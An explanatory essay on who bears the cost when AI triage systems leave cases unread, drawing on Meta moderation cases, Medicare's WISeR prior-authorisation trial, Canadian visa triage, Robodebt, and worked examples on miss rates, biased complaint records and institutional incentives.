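# Who bears the cost when AI triage withholds human attention by default

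## What does it mean to withhold attention by default?

AI triage is the use of software, usually a machine-learning model, to decide which incoming cases a person will look at. Welfare offices, immigration departments, insurers and social media companies adopt it mostly because they receive more claims and complaints than their staff can read. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review of the ethics of disaster technology, defines triage as deciding who gets attention, treatment or rescue first when there aren't enough people or time to meet every need. In an emergency room, patients who aren't seen first are generally seen later. When a model sorts paperwork, often no person ever looks at the cases it doesn't select unless the applicant notices that something has gone wrong and complains.

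Who is harmed when a triage model makes a mistake depends a good deal on what the institution does with unread cases and on how hard it is to complain. Researchers studied both long before institutions used AI, in programmes that used clerks and form letters to sort cases.

### One report, start to finish

The Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes an Instagram account that shared only AI-made or manipulated pictures of Indian women. It posted an image of a nude woman with the face of an Indian public figure. Another user, worried that teenagers could see such pictures, reported it as pornography. Nobody at Meta, Instagram's owner, read the report. Meta's system closed it after 48 hours, and the picture stayed up. The user appealed, and the system closed the appeal too. The user then went to the Oversight Board, an outside body that can overrule Meta's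 moderation decisions. Meta decided that leaving the picture up had been a mistake, and removed it, only after the Board took up the case.

Meta told the Oversight Board that, except for child sexual abuse material, its system may close any report "if our technology does not detect a high likelihood of a violation" and no one reviews it within 48 hours. In the case behind the Board's *Image of gender-based violence* (2023), Meta said that it ranks content for review by signals that include how far a post is spreading and how severe the company considers that type of violation. One user in that case made three reports about a post mocking a beaten Syrian activist, and the system closed them all unread.

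Triage is the sorting of cases to decide which get scarce attention first, later or not at all. The cut-off is the score or rank below which a case gets no human attention; for Meta, it is whatever estimate the company counts as a high likelihood. The attention default is what happens to a case if no person looks at it; on Instagram, the report closes and the post stays. The system passes over a case when it does not select it for human attention. A missed case, or false negative, is a passed-over case that needed attention.

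Many cases are passed over without being missed. The Board decided a companion case about an AI-made image of an American public figure being groped. Meta had removed the image automatically because it matched one already on file as breaking the rules. The user who posted it appealed, and the system closed that appeal unread too. The Board agreed with the removal, so Meta's system had passed over both appeals but missed only the one in the other case.

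### The cut-off and the people below it

Staff time usually determines where a cut-off falls. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) formalizes a common set-up. Each person has a true score, r, which is either how much attention would help them or the probability of the outcome the institution cares about. Nobody can see r, so an algorithm predicts a score for each person. The designer then picks a threshold τ between 0 and 1 and flags the top 1 − τ of people by predicted score. If τ is 0.8, staff see the top fifth. The paper reasonably assumes that people with higher predicted scores have higher true scores on average. But someone with a low predicted score can still have a high true score, and even a model that is right about the group will pass that person over.

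Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims a month and has staff to read 200, so it sets τ at 0.8. Of the 1,000 claims, 250 contain a complication that only a person would catch, and the model places 150 of these in the top 200. Staff read those 150, along with 50 claims that did not need them. The system misses the other 100 complicated claims, so its miss rate, the share of cases needing attention that it passes over, is 100 out of 250, or 40%. A manager who checked the 800 unread files would get a lower figure, since only 100 of them, or one in eight, needed a reader. Both figures are correct, and calculating either requires reading files that the system set aside.

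A cut-off by rank also moves with the workload. If claims double and the number of staff stays the same, staff who read the top fifth of claims can now read only the top tenth, so the same claim might be read in March but not in April. This matters because workload is often the reason for adopting these systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), which examines the Canadian federal government's public register of its AI systems, found that many entries give reducing workload or managing backlogs as the goal.

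### Refusal, delay, closure, approval

What becomes of the 100 missed claimants depends on something the model has no part in, namely the office's rule for unread files.

Under the harshest rule, refusal, the office pays only the claims that a person has approved in time, so the 100 get nothing. Offices can refuse by default without using AI. Moynihan, in *Making SNAP Interviews More Flexible Increases Take-up*, describes the interview that applicants must complete for SNAP, the American food-benefit programme also known as food stamps. In many places the office picks the time and mails a notice, which some applicants receive after the time has passed. Anyone who hasn't completed the interview within the 30-day application window has to start again. A refusal for a missed step like this, rather than for ineligibility, is called a procedural denial.

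If the office only delays the unread files, it eventually pays all 100 claimants. The model has made the same errors, but they now hurt mainly the people who cannot wait. Two extra months may barely affect a claimant with savings, while one who is behind on the rent may lose the flat. Patients face the same problem when an insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay for it, known as prior authorisation, and the request sits unread.

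Under closure, the office drops the file without deciding anything, so whoever wanted a change loses. Automatic closing left the Indian woman's picture up and kept the American one down. Closing the report on the first picture had the same effect as rejecting the user's request to remove it and approving the post. In the Canadian register, the federal employment department lists a model that identifies unemployment-insurance cases in which recalculating the benefit would change nothing. If staff skip those files, a claimant the model has misjudged keeps receiving the wrong amount and gets no letter, because nobody has made a decision.

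When the default is approval, the office pays every claim that staff do not pull out for a check, so the 100 get their money. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) describes a similar practice at Canada's immigration department, where a triage system gives some temporary visa applications an automated positive finding on eligibility, although officers formally keep their discretion. Mistakes under this rule mostly harm the institution or a third party, such as an account holder whose bank lets a thief's transfer through. They can still harm the claimant if the office pays too little, or pays too much and later asks for the money back.

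### Attention as help, attention as scrutiny

Whether being passed over harms someone depends on what the attention is for. Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, worked with the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office on a model to predict who would return to the criminal justice system within six months. The aim was to prepare social-service plans for about 150 people at the top of the list. If one of them turned up on a new misdemeanour case, the office could offer a diversion programme or another favourable outcome in place of traditional sentencing. Someone the model left off the list, who then returned to court and got the usual treatment, would have cause to complain. But if the same list went to prosecutors who wanted harsher sentences, the people on it would be the ones with cause to complain. Rodolfa and colleagues recognised that risk and wrote that they had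 worked closely with the organisations involved to prevent such misuse.

Whether attention is help or scrutiny affects how evaluators check a system for unfairness. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024), a framework for testing language models for bias, recommends comparing groups by false negatives where an intervention assists people and by false positives where it punishes them. A nurse's call or a caseworker's careful reading is help, while a fraud check is scrutiny that most people would be glad to avoid. The people harmed by withheld attention are those who needed such help and did not get it.

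A review can be both scrutiny and help. When a moderator opens a report about a sexual deepfake, the review is scrutiny for the account that posted it and help for the woman in the picture. A benefits officer who opens a file may find an allowance the claimant never asked for, or a reason to stop the payments. The claimant cannot know in advance which it will be, so some people who need attention may keep quiet.

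### Getting noticed

Someone the system has wrongly passed over usually has to make an effort to get noticed. Scholars of public administration call the costs of dealing with an institution administrative burden. *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net* (Herd and Moynihan, 2025) divides these into learning, compliance and psychological costs. Learning costs include the effort a pensioner spends finding out that a heating subsidy exists and who qualifies for it. Compliance costs are the time and effort spent meeting demands, such as filling in a form, photocopying a payslip or waiting on hold for an hour. Psychological costs are the feelings that come with the encounter, such as the shame of paying with food stamps in front of the neighbours.

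The Instagram case shows that learning costs can be high even for experts. An Indian charity that helps victims get AI-made sexual images removed told the Board that it had never heard of the rule this picture broke, a ban on "derogatory sexualized photoshop". It had been reporting such images under other rules. Victims who are not famous may also have to find and report every copy themselves, which the Board called resource-intensive and traumatising.

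Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014) stress in *Administrative Burden* that many burdens serve legitimate ends, such as telling eligible applicants from ineligible ones. Some people defend hurdles, or ordeals, as a way to put off those who need help least. But burdens also lower take-up, the share of eligible people who receive a benefit. Moynihan and colleagues cited an estimate of two-thirds for SNAP (food stamps) and put take-up close to 100% for Social Security, the near-universal American pension. Burdens can continue after a successful application, since many programmes require recertification, a periodic check that a recipient still qualifies. People tend to end up with whatever happens if they do nothing, which researchers call the default effect, so the rule for unread files matters even where complaining is easy.

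Contestability is how far an affected person can in practice question a decision and have it corrected. A parking ticket is contestable if the driver can find out where to object, and someone other than the warden considers the objection and cancels the fine if the driver was right. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes much the same test for decisions backed by AI: a visible way to challenge the decision, a prompt and impartial review, and an explanation and remedy that make sense. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) uses the word more loosely, to mean the ability to contest, appeal or challenge an algorithmic decision. Instagram's process meets the looser definition, since the user could and did appeal, but it fails the stricter test because nobody reconsidered the decision until an outside body stepped in.

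Contesting a decision also differs from what computer scientists call recourse. As *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) explains, a person seeking recourse accepts that the decision was correct but wants a different one, while a person contesting it thinks it was wrong. A refused borrower who pays off a credit card and reapplies is seeking recourse, but one who shows the bank that the debt on file belongs to another customer is contesting the refusal. People whose cases were missed need to contest the decision, but often they have to reapply instead. A SNAP applicant who missed the interview and starts over may have been eligible all along, and a second application does not correct the first refusal.

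### What a missed case costs

A missed case can harm people in four ways, and for each we need to ask who is harmed. The most obvious harm is losing the thing itself, such as a benefit, a treatment or the removal of a picture. Waiting is also a harm, even when the institution eventually puts everything right. In the deepfake case, the Board thought that even a 48-hour delay could do harm, and a benefit that arrives in the third month does not undo an eviction in the second.

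The work of contesting a decision may also fall on somebody other than the person harmed. The Oversight Board's 2026 decision *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* concerns an eight-second Instagram clip of a woman adjusting her dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. Meta's detection system flagged the post as possibly harmful the next day but did not prioritise it for human review. Two users reported it and one appealed, but still nobody reviewed it. The woman had lost control of her image and had already closed her own account, and the user who appealed was her friend. After the Board raised the case, Meta's experts reviewed the video and decided that it broke no rule and only needed hiding from minors. The Board overruled them.

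The remaining harm is never learning that a mistake was made. The Board noted that users may not know their appeals can close unread, and a claimant whose file nobody opened may know even less. Unless staff sample the unread files, institutions also learn of missed cases mainly through complaints, so people who do not complain are missing from the error figures. In the video case, Meta told the Board that it had no indication the woman was "a real person", because she had not reported the video.

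## Where do automated systems already decide who reaches a human, and with what results?

The Oversight Board could make Meta explain what had happened to a report that nobody read, but patients, visa applicants and benefit claimants rarely have a body that can demand such explanations for them. Outsiders learn about the systems that sort these cases mainly from lawsuits, public-records requests, hospital surveys and people's own accounts. The fullest record concerns a Medicare trial that began in January 2026.

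### Medicare's approval trial

Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in rural Oklahoma, has for several years driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for a spinal injection. On a trip in February, he learned that he now needed approval in advance, according to his account in a KFF Health News report republished by Local News Matters (2026). He got the injection on another trip about a month later, and the two trips took ten hours of driving in all. His clinic then wanted him to come back to fill in a form about how he felt, and he hasn't gone.

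The new requirement comes from Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR), a trial that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs in Medicare, the American public health insurance for people who are 65 or older or disabled. In traditional Medicare, doctors have mostly treated patients first and billed afterwards. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, cites an earlier finding that staff manually review less than 1% of claims (GAO, 2026). WISeR operates in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and applies to 13 services that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, including injections like Curry's, skin substitutes for chronic wounds, and kyphoplasty, a surgery for spinal fractures. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* cites an estimate by the health research organisation KFF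 that the trial would cover 207,500 people in its first year.

A different technology company handles each state. A clinic uploads the patient's records to the company's portal, and the software quickly approves requests that meet Medicare's criteria. Jeremy Friese, who runs Humata Health, which handles Oklahoma, told KFF Health News that there is an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the clinical data support approval. By that figure, about one in eight such cases is not approved immediately.

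CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal, which CMS calls a non-affirmation, so the software cannot refuse a request by itself. By default, a patient whose request the software has not approved waits until a person reads it. A doctor can avoid the wait by treating the patient without approval and sending in the claim afterwards, but then the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays, and the clinic may not be paid for the work.

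Most of the work of correcting a refusal falls on the clinic. It can resubmit a request any number of times, and each time it can ask for its doctor to speak with a reviewer. The formal appeal comes later because, as GAO describes the process, a provider or patient appeals a denied claim, and doctors generally file claims after treatment. A patient still waiting for an injection therefore depends on the clinic to try again. CMS advises patients with questions about a decision to ask their doctor.

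### What the companies earn from a refusal

Under WISeR, CMS pays the companies a share of what Medicare saves. It calculates the payment for each refusal that stands by taking the average amount Medicare spends on that service in the region, then applying a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the quality of the company's work. CMS reimburses the contractors that ordinarily process Medicare claims for the cost of their reviews, whatever the outcome.

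CMS argues that the scheme discourages wrongful refusals. CMS pays nothing for a refusal that a clinic overturns by resubmitting or appealing, and it pays only once per patient for a given service. The company covers the cost of every repeat review, so it saves money by getting the first review right. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or drop a company from the trial.

Except for the audits, these protections work only if someone contests the refusal. Suppose a company wrongly refuses 100 injections, and clinics resubmit 60 of them and win every time. The company earns nothing on those 60, but it can still earn its fee on the other 40, where the clinic ran out of staff time or the patient gave up. The penalty for poor work is also small. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records of the trial, found in the agency's reporting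 guide that low quality scores cut a company's payments by only 5 to 10%. This doesn't prove that any company refused a valid request for the money, but a company can profit from a wrongful refusal if nobody challenges it.

### Delays that CMS documented, and errors that doctors suspect

The best evidence of delay comes from CMS, which had little reason to exaggerate the faults of its own programme. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes warning letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. In New Jersey, 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although the company had agreed to issue a first decision within three. The Arizona company had sent no decision letters at all. Providers in Washington had complained of blank or incomplete letters, and CMS questioned the pattern of the Washington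 company's refusals. The New Jersey company accepted "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes. The Arizona company blamed a compressed start and said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review.

The letters do not show what happened to individual patients. The most detailed source on that is *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, an April 2026 report from Senator Cantwell's office that uses a hospital association's survey of 16 Washington hospitals. Hospitals said that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks just to get approved. Fierce Healthcare's *AI-powered prior authorizations for Medicare have greatly delayed care* reports that at one hospital system, standard authorisations went from three days to between 15 and 20, and nearly 100 patients were waiting for spinal injections.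 Sixteen hospitals are a small group, and they have their own reasons to dislike the paperwork, but their account fits the letters.

Some patients were in pain while they waited for approval. In feedback included in EFF's records, an Ohio provider described watching three patients cry at the bedside because they had heard nothing about a kyphoplasty. A New Jersey physician told KFF Health News that one patient went to hospital for more expensive care before the approval arrived. Clinics lost money too. A Phoenix pain doctor said in May that Medicare had still not paid for nine epidurals.

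Ohio also shows that clinics can face delays even when the default favours the patient. About a month before the launch, the state's company, Innovaccer, told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the full system was ready, which should have protected patients from mistaken refusals. But CMS wrote in February that the company's portal was still not working by its extended deadline of 5 February. Even with an approval, a clinic needed a tracking number before it could schedule the procedure and get paid, and one provider reported waiting more than a month and a half for one.

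It is harder to tell how much AI is to blame for wrong refusals. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, said a reviewer refused a patient's surgery because of numbness, though he had documented four times that the patient had none. An Arizona doctor who requested an injection in a patient's neck received a refusal about the middle of the back. Doctors suspect that AI garbled or invented details in cases like these. Friese said he hadn't heard of any such errors, and the companies say that people make the final decisions. A hurried human reviewer could have made either mistake. Some of the trouble had nothing to do with AI. PYMNTS traces payment delays in Arizona to tracking numbers that often arrived days after the approval.

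The Texas figures give a rough idea of how much a person's attention matters. According to PYMNTS, the company there approves about 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after physician review. Physicians therefore approve more than half of the requests that fail at first, about 22 of every 38. Some of those 22 may have failed because of incomplete records rather than a software error, in which case patients whose doctors have the staff to send better records the first time would avoid the extra wait.

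### The case for the trial

CMS has reasons for wanting more checks. The health department's inspector general warned that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes had risen nearly 700% in two years, and Medicare's advisory commission had flagged kyphoplasty as overused. Some unnecessary procedures also harm patients. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre that runs the trial, says it aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care. He acknowledges that only a small percentage of providers commit waste, fraud or abuse, so most of the clinics doing the extra paperwork have done nothing wrong. CMS planned to exempt doctors who win approval at least 90% of the time, starting in July.

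The trial reduces treatment. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, summarises a *JAMA* study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett that compared the six trial states with other states over the first six months. Epidural steroid injections fell by 7% in the trial states and rose by 14% elsewhere. Use of the other targeted services fell by 22% in the trial states and by 4% elsewhere. Services that CMS had planned to include but then left out showed no significant difference, so a general decline in the trial states is unlikely to explain the results.

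However, the effect faded between the first quarter and the second, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the procedures that weren't performed would have been wasteful. The total falls by the same amount whether a patient never needed the injection or gave up after two refusals. The count also came from electronic health records for all patients, not just those on Medicare.

The trial is due to run until the end of 2031. GAO concluded in May that CMS should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect, but in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it.

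### Canada's visitor visas

Canada's immigration department sorts applications for temporary visas with a much simpler kind of model, a decision tree, which takes each application through a series of branching conditions until it reaches a category. *Is This Not Enough?* examined the government's impact assessment of the system, an outside technical review by the National Research Council, and what applicants wrote on Reddit. The council's reviewers suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the tree because it is easier to explain.

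The software sorts applications into tiers by complexity and finds some applicants eligible automatically. An officer still checks those applicants for other grounds on which Canada might exclude them, and officers make every refusal. Applicants outside the automatic group wait for an officer to assess their eligibility. So the people hurt by a sorting mistake are those with straightforward applications who wait longer because the model put them in a slower tier. Officers do not see the triage rules or the software's analysis, which should keep them from copying its assessment but also leaves them unable to tell an applicant why a file took so long.

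The government rated the system's overall impact as moderate, the second of four levels, which covers effects that a person can recover from. It rated the effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact" because the system only sorts files and automates only favourable findings. Only nine of the form's 65 risk questions invite a long written answer. In the assessment, the government mentions bias tests and audit trails but repeatedly notes that many of these documents are not public.

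Applicants described a different experience. The researchers collected 3,227 posts from five immigration forums in September 2025, and about 5% fell into the three groups specifically about temporary visas. One person had watched the official processing time grow from around 210 days to over 390, and others compared their waits to estimate when they might hear back. A pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth in November, but they had already been refused visas. She asked whether to apply again or wait until the next year. Another person said an officer had refused a friend a transit visa for a four-hour stopover because of insufficient funds, after the friend reported having C$1,500 for the stay.

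Few of these people disputed the refusal, even when they thought it made no sense. They didn't know what the officer had found lacking, so they had little to contest. Instead, they mostly asked each other how much money to show or which papers to add, and then planned another application.

The posts don't show whether triage made anyone wait longer. Applicants rarely mentioned the software, and their complaints about vague refusals may have more to do with Chinook, a separate Excel-based tool that condenses visa files into short summaries. Lawyers have blamed Chinook for refusals that read like templates. Triage could have shortened the wait for everyone by saving officers' time on easy files, or it could have moved easy files ahead and made the rest wait longer. The government could settle the question by publishing waiting times for each tier before and after it introduced the system.

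### Claims staff and insurers who say a person decides

In Canada, the software passes some people automatically and leaves the rest to an officer. Elsewhere, software prepares or guides a decision that a person formally makes, and the dispute is over how much that person really decides.

*As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) describes a tool that the US Department of Veterans Affairs uses to speed up its review of benefit claims. Employees said the tool makes mistakes, which can delay or deny benefits. Staff who use a tool every day are well placed to notice its faults. A rise in errors while the department automates is weaker evidence, since the number of claims, the rules or the experience of the staff may have changed too. A fair test would compare similar claims handled with and without the tool.

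The best-known lawsuit concerns Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare. *AI-Generated Denials*, a law review article, cites a 2023 series in the health news outlet STAT by Casey Ross and Bob Herman, who reported that insurers were using algorithms to cut off care for older patients. More than fifty members of Congress then asked CMS for closer oversight. Raza, Gerke and Silcox (2026) write in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* that reports of AI-assisted blanket refusals have since increased, and that some major hospitals and clinics have left the insurers' networks.

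A UnitedHealth subsidiary used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how many days of nursing-home or rehabilitation care patients leaving hospital would need, based on comparisons with earlier patients. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. They alleged that the company let the estimate override the patients' doctors and stopped paying while patients still needed care. If that is true, payment ended on a cut-off date by default, and a patient who did nothing had to leave the nursing home or pay the bill.

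The families also alleged that more than 90% of appealed refusals were overturned, and that the company knew very few patients would appeal. The 90% figure is not an error rate for all refusals, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. It said the tool helps staff and families plan a patient's care, and that the company decides what to pay for under Medicare's rules.

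In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaces them. He let the families pursue two, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Both depend on the company's policy documents, which told patients that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. He did not decide whether the families' account of the software was true.

### Robodebt

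Australia has held a full inquiry into Robodebt, a scheme that removed human checks but used no AI. It ran from 2015 to 2019 and looked for welfare recipients who had earned more than they reported. The software compared the tax office's figure for a person's annual income with what the person had told the welfare agency every fortnight. If the totals disagreed and the person didn't explain the difference, the software spread the annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and calculated a debt.

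Averaging works only for people with steady earnings. A student might earn A$26,000 in six months of full-time work, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other six months, truthfully reporting no income. The software spreads her earnings evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. It therefore counts A$13,000 as undeclared income for her 13 fortnights on benefits and calculates that she was overpaid.

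Before Robodebt, a compliance officer would have looked into a mismatch like this and could have asked the employer for payroll records. The scheme saved that labour by making recipients go online and prove what they had earned, sometimes with payslips several years old from employers that no longer existed. Some letters went to old addresses, so a person might first hear of the matter through a demand for payment. Without human review, the default outcome was a debt, and it fell hardest on people with casual or irregular work, because averaging misstated their earnings most.

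In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission found that government lawyers had warned against averaging before the scheme began, and it heard from the mothers of young men who had taken their own lives after the agency pursued them for debts. By the time a federal court approved a settlement in 2021, the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected roughly A$750 million of it.

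Robodebt applied the same faulty calculation to everyone it selected, whereas AI triage models that rank cases usually make errors that are hard to predict. That uniformity made Robodebt's error easier to prove once someone got it to court, but the government did not concede until November 2019, in a test case, that a debt calculated this way was invalid.

### Counting the people nobody noticed

Income averaging alone could never justify a debt, so Australia could count the people it had harmed by finding the debts based on averaging alone. In the other cases, some refusals and delays are justified and others are not, and the available totals do not separate them.

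EFF's records show that two WISeR companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that the Washington company refused more than it approved. They do not show how many of those patients met Medicare's criteria. The Texas figures give a better indication, since physicians went on to approve 22 of every 38 requests that failed at first, but they do not show whether the other 16 should have been approved too.

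Individual stories leave out the same people as complaint figures do. A patient who took the first refusal as final would probably appear in neither. Similarly, the visa researchers could not collect posts that people had deleted, some of which may have concerned the most sensitive cases.

The cases also do not show what would have happened without the software, which depends on what would have replaced it. Most of these procedures needed no approval in Washington before WISeR, so it clearly made patients there wait. It might have been faster or slower than human reviewers checking the same requests without AI. No state tried that, so the evidence cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of requiring approval at all.

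Bair (2026), in *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare*, warns that badly run approval systems can create inequities that are hard to see. Medicare could look for them by having independent clinicians review a random sample of refused requests, including those that nobody resubmitted. CMS already audits the companies' decisions against its coverage criteria. If it published separate results for patients whose clinics resubmitted and those whose clinics did not, outsiders could see how many patients had a valid request refused and never resubmitted.

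## How can errors spread evenly still cost some people more?

Suppose Medicare did publish separate results for the two kinds of clinic, and the software wrongly refused the same share of valid requests at both. Patients whose clinics never resubmit would still be worse off, because their refusals would stand. A made-up benefits office shows how big that difference can get.

### An illustration with 10,000 claims

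The office receives 10,000 claims, and 1,000 of the claimants need help that only a person can give, such as spotting an allowance they didn't know to ask for. Half of those 1,000 belong to group A, perhaps people with a welfare adviser, and half to group B, people without one. A model selects the 2,000 claims that staff can read, and the office closes the other 8,000 unread.

The model selects 80% of the people who need help in each group. Staff therefore help 400 people in A and 400 in B, and the system misses 100 in each. An auditor would find a 20% miss rate in both groups and would probably pass the system as fair.

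The missed people then have to contest the decision to get it reversed, and everyone who contests wins. In A, 40% of them contest, but in B only 10% do.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who need help | 500 | 500 |
| Helped after staff read the claim | 400 | 400 |
| Missed | 100 | 100 |
| Contested and won | 40 | 10 |
| Mistakes left standing | 60 | 90 |

A missed person in group B has a 90% chance of going without help, compared with 60% in group A. If going without help costs $1,000, being missed costs someone in A $600 on average and someone in B $900. For the two groups to bear the same total cost, the system would have to miss only about 67 people in B for every 100 in A.

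So equal miss rates don't guarantee equal harm. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues more broadly that no simple metric ensures fair decisions, and that biased labels are perhaps the most serious obstacle. Labels are the recorded outcomes a model learns from, and in this office they would come from complaints.

### What the office's records would show

Of the 200 people the system missed, the managers know only about the 50 who complained, and 40 of those are in group A. Based on those complaints, the system appears to have missed 50 of the 850 people known to need help, or about 6%, when it really missed 20%. It also seems to fail group A much more often, missing 9% of the known cases there and about 2% in group B.

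A manager who wanted to treat the groups equally would conclude that the system is biased against A. Suppose engineers retune the model using the complaints, and it now misses 50 people in A and 150 in B. Complaints fall to 20 from A and 15 from B, so the office records 35 errors instead of 50, and the groups look almost equal. But uncorrected mistakes have risen from 150 to 165, and 135 of them are in B. On average, for every 10 missed cases that move from A to B, the office records 3 fewer errors and 3 more people go without help.

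*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) tested five algorithms for choosing which pieces of text people should label next, and compared their accuracy on African American English and on other writing. The algorithm that looked fairest when judged by the biased observed labels was the least fair when judged by more reliable ones. Looking for performance gaps could also identify the wrong group as disadvantaged, which is the mistake the office's managers made.

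Real complaint records can be lopsided too. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, studied residents' reports of street tree problems to New York City's parks department, a system that did not involve AI. A neighbourhood may send few reports because it has few fallen branches or because its residents seldom report them. The researchers used duplicate reports to distinguish these causes. The first report shows that a problem exists, and the number of further reports before the city deals with it shows how readily people there report things. If ten fallen trees each lie for ten days after the first report and draw 20 more reports between them, that is 0.2 reports per tree per day, which implies that such a tree lies for five days on average before anyone reports it.

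For the same type of problem, some neighbourhoods reported three times as fast as others. Reporting was faster where incomes were higher and where more residents were white or had degrees. People may behave differently when contesting a refusal of their own claim, so the gap there could be larger or smaller.

Some institutions have measured their own mistakes the way the office does. TikTok's *DSA Transparency report* (2023), published under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, defined the error rate of the company's automated removals as the proportion of videos and ads that it reinstated after an appeal, which was about 6%. By this definition, a wrongly removed video counts as an error only if the person who posted it appealed. TikTok does at least notify people when it removes a video, so they know there is something to contest.

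Davy explains in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that successful appeals can't stand in for an error rate because people and groups differ considerably in how readily they appeal. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in one quarter, to 66.6 million. Total appeals stayed level, while successful ones more than doubled. Meta had probably removed more innocent posts, but outsiders couldn't tell how many. Meta could find out by having people check a sample of its decisions. Davy, who used to work on such measures at the design company Canva, writes that big platforms already do this internally.

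The EU now requires platforms to publish the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system catches. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first standardised reports, which cover the second half of 2025. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100% and a recall of 52%, which means a miss rate of 48%.

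Both figures can be right, because most posts break no rules and a system that leaves them alone is nearly always correct. In the made-up office, likewise, a model that selected nobody would be right about 9,000 of the 10,000 claimants. The model that finds 80% of the people who need help is right about only 8,600, because it also selects 1,200 people who don't need any. A manager who picked the more accurate model would therefore pick the one that helps no one.

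The EU asks for results in each of its 24 official languages, which could show whether a system misses more in some languages than in others, but in the new reports only Facebook and Instagram covered them all. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' posts, so low that the company may have been measuring something else.

A skewed record can become more skewed when managers act on it. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) models a precinct with one officer and two regions, where recorded crimes determine the officer's odds of going to each region the next day. The officer records crime only in the region he visits, so a region that gets more visits builds up a longer record, which brings more visits. In the office, staff who read more claims from A will find more people in A who need help. If the office trains the model on what staff find, the model will select even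 more claims from A.

However, selective records don't always work against the group that people already treat worse. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) considers a biased hiring manager who holds African American applicants to a higher standard than white applicants. An algorithm that learns from the productivity of the people he hired would predict higher productivity for African American applicants and hire more of them.

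The office could see a similar reversal if some complaints failed. Suppose people in A file 80 complaints and win 40, while people in B, who complain only about the most blatant mistakes, file 12 and win 10. A model that learns from the number of successful complaints would favour A, but one that learns which complaints tend to succeed would favour B. A manager has to know how cases get into an error record to tell which group it favours.

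### Why the office stops reading too early

Suppose an uncorrected mistake costs the claimant $1,000, reversing one costs the office $100, and reading a claim costs the office $20. Reading another 2,000 claims would cost the office $40,000. If that caught half of the missed people, 50 in each group, complaints would fall from 50 to 25, saving the office $2,500, and uncorrected mistakes would fall from 150 to 75, saving claimants $75,000.

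The extra reading is worth doing because it costs $40,000 and saves $77,500 in all. But the office pays the full cost and gets back only $2,500, while the other $75,000 goes to people outside it. A manager who looked only at the office's accounts would turn down the extra reading.

At the same prices, a missed case costs the office $25 on average, because a quarter of missed people complain and each reversal costs $100. Spending $20 to read a claim is therefore worthwhile for the office only if the claimant has at least an 80% chance of needing help. If the office also counted the claimants' losses, a missed case would cost $775, and reading would be worthwhile down to a chance of about one in 39. The chance is one in 20 among the extra 2,000 claims, so reading them is worthwhile only if the claimants' losses count.

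Reading even the original 2,000 claims costs the office $40,000 in total and saves it only $20,000 in reversals. So a real office with costs like these must read claims for some other reason, such as a legal duty or because its staff want to help people.

The office also has a financial incentive to favour group A. Catching a missed person saves it an average of $40 in A and $10 in B, although the person in B gains more.

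This treats the $1,000 as a loss that nobody else gains, such as the cost of an eviction. If it is instead a benefit that the office owes but hasn't paid, the office keeps the money. The extra reading would then cost the office another $75,000. Paying out the money creates no overall saving, so the argument for reading would be that the office owes it. The companies in the Medicare trial can similarly gain from unchallenged mistakes.

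A fine for every mistake the office reversed could make the extra reading worth its cost, but the fine would have to be more than $1,500 because so few people complain. Such a fine would also give the office a reason to make complaining harder. A fine for mistakes that inspectors find in a random sample of unread claims would avoid that problem.

A legal duty to read certain claims prevents managers from choosing to leave them unread, although staff might meet it with a quick glance. The benefits office's accounts also leave out some of the costs of its errors. When a missed payment leads to an eviction, for example, the city may have to pay for a shelter bed. A government that counted the cost of shelter along with the cost of reading claims would have more reason to fund the reading.

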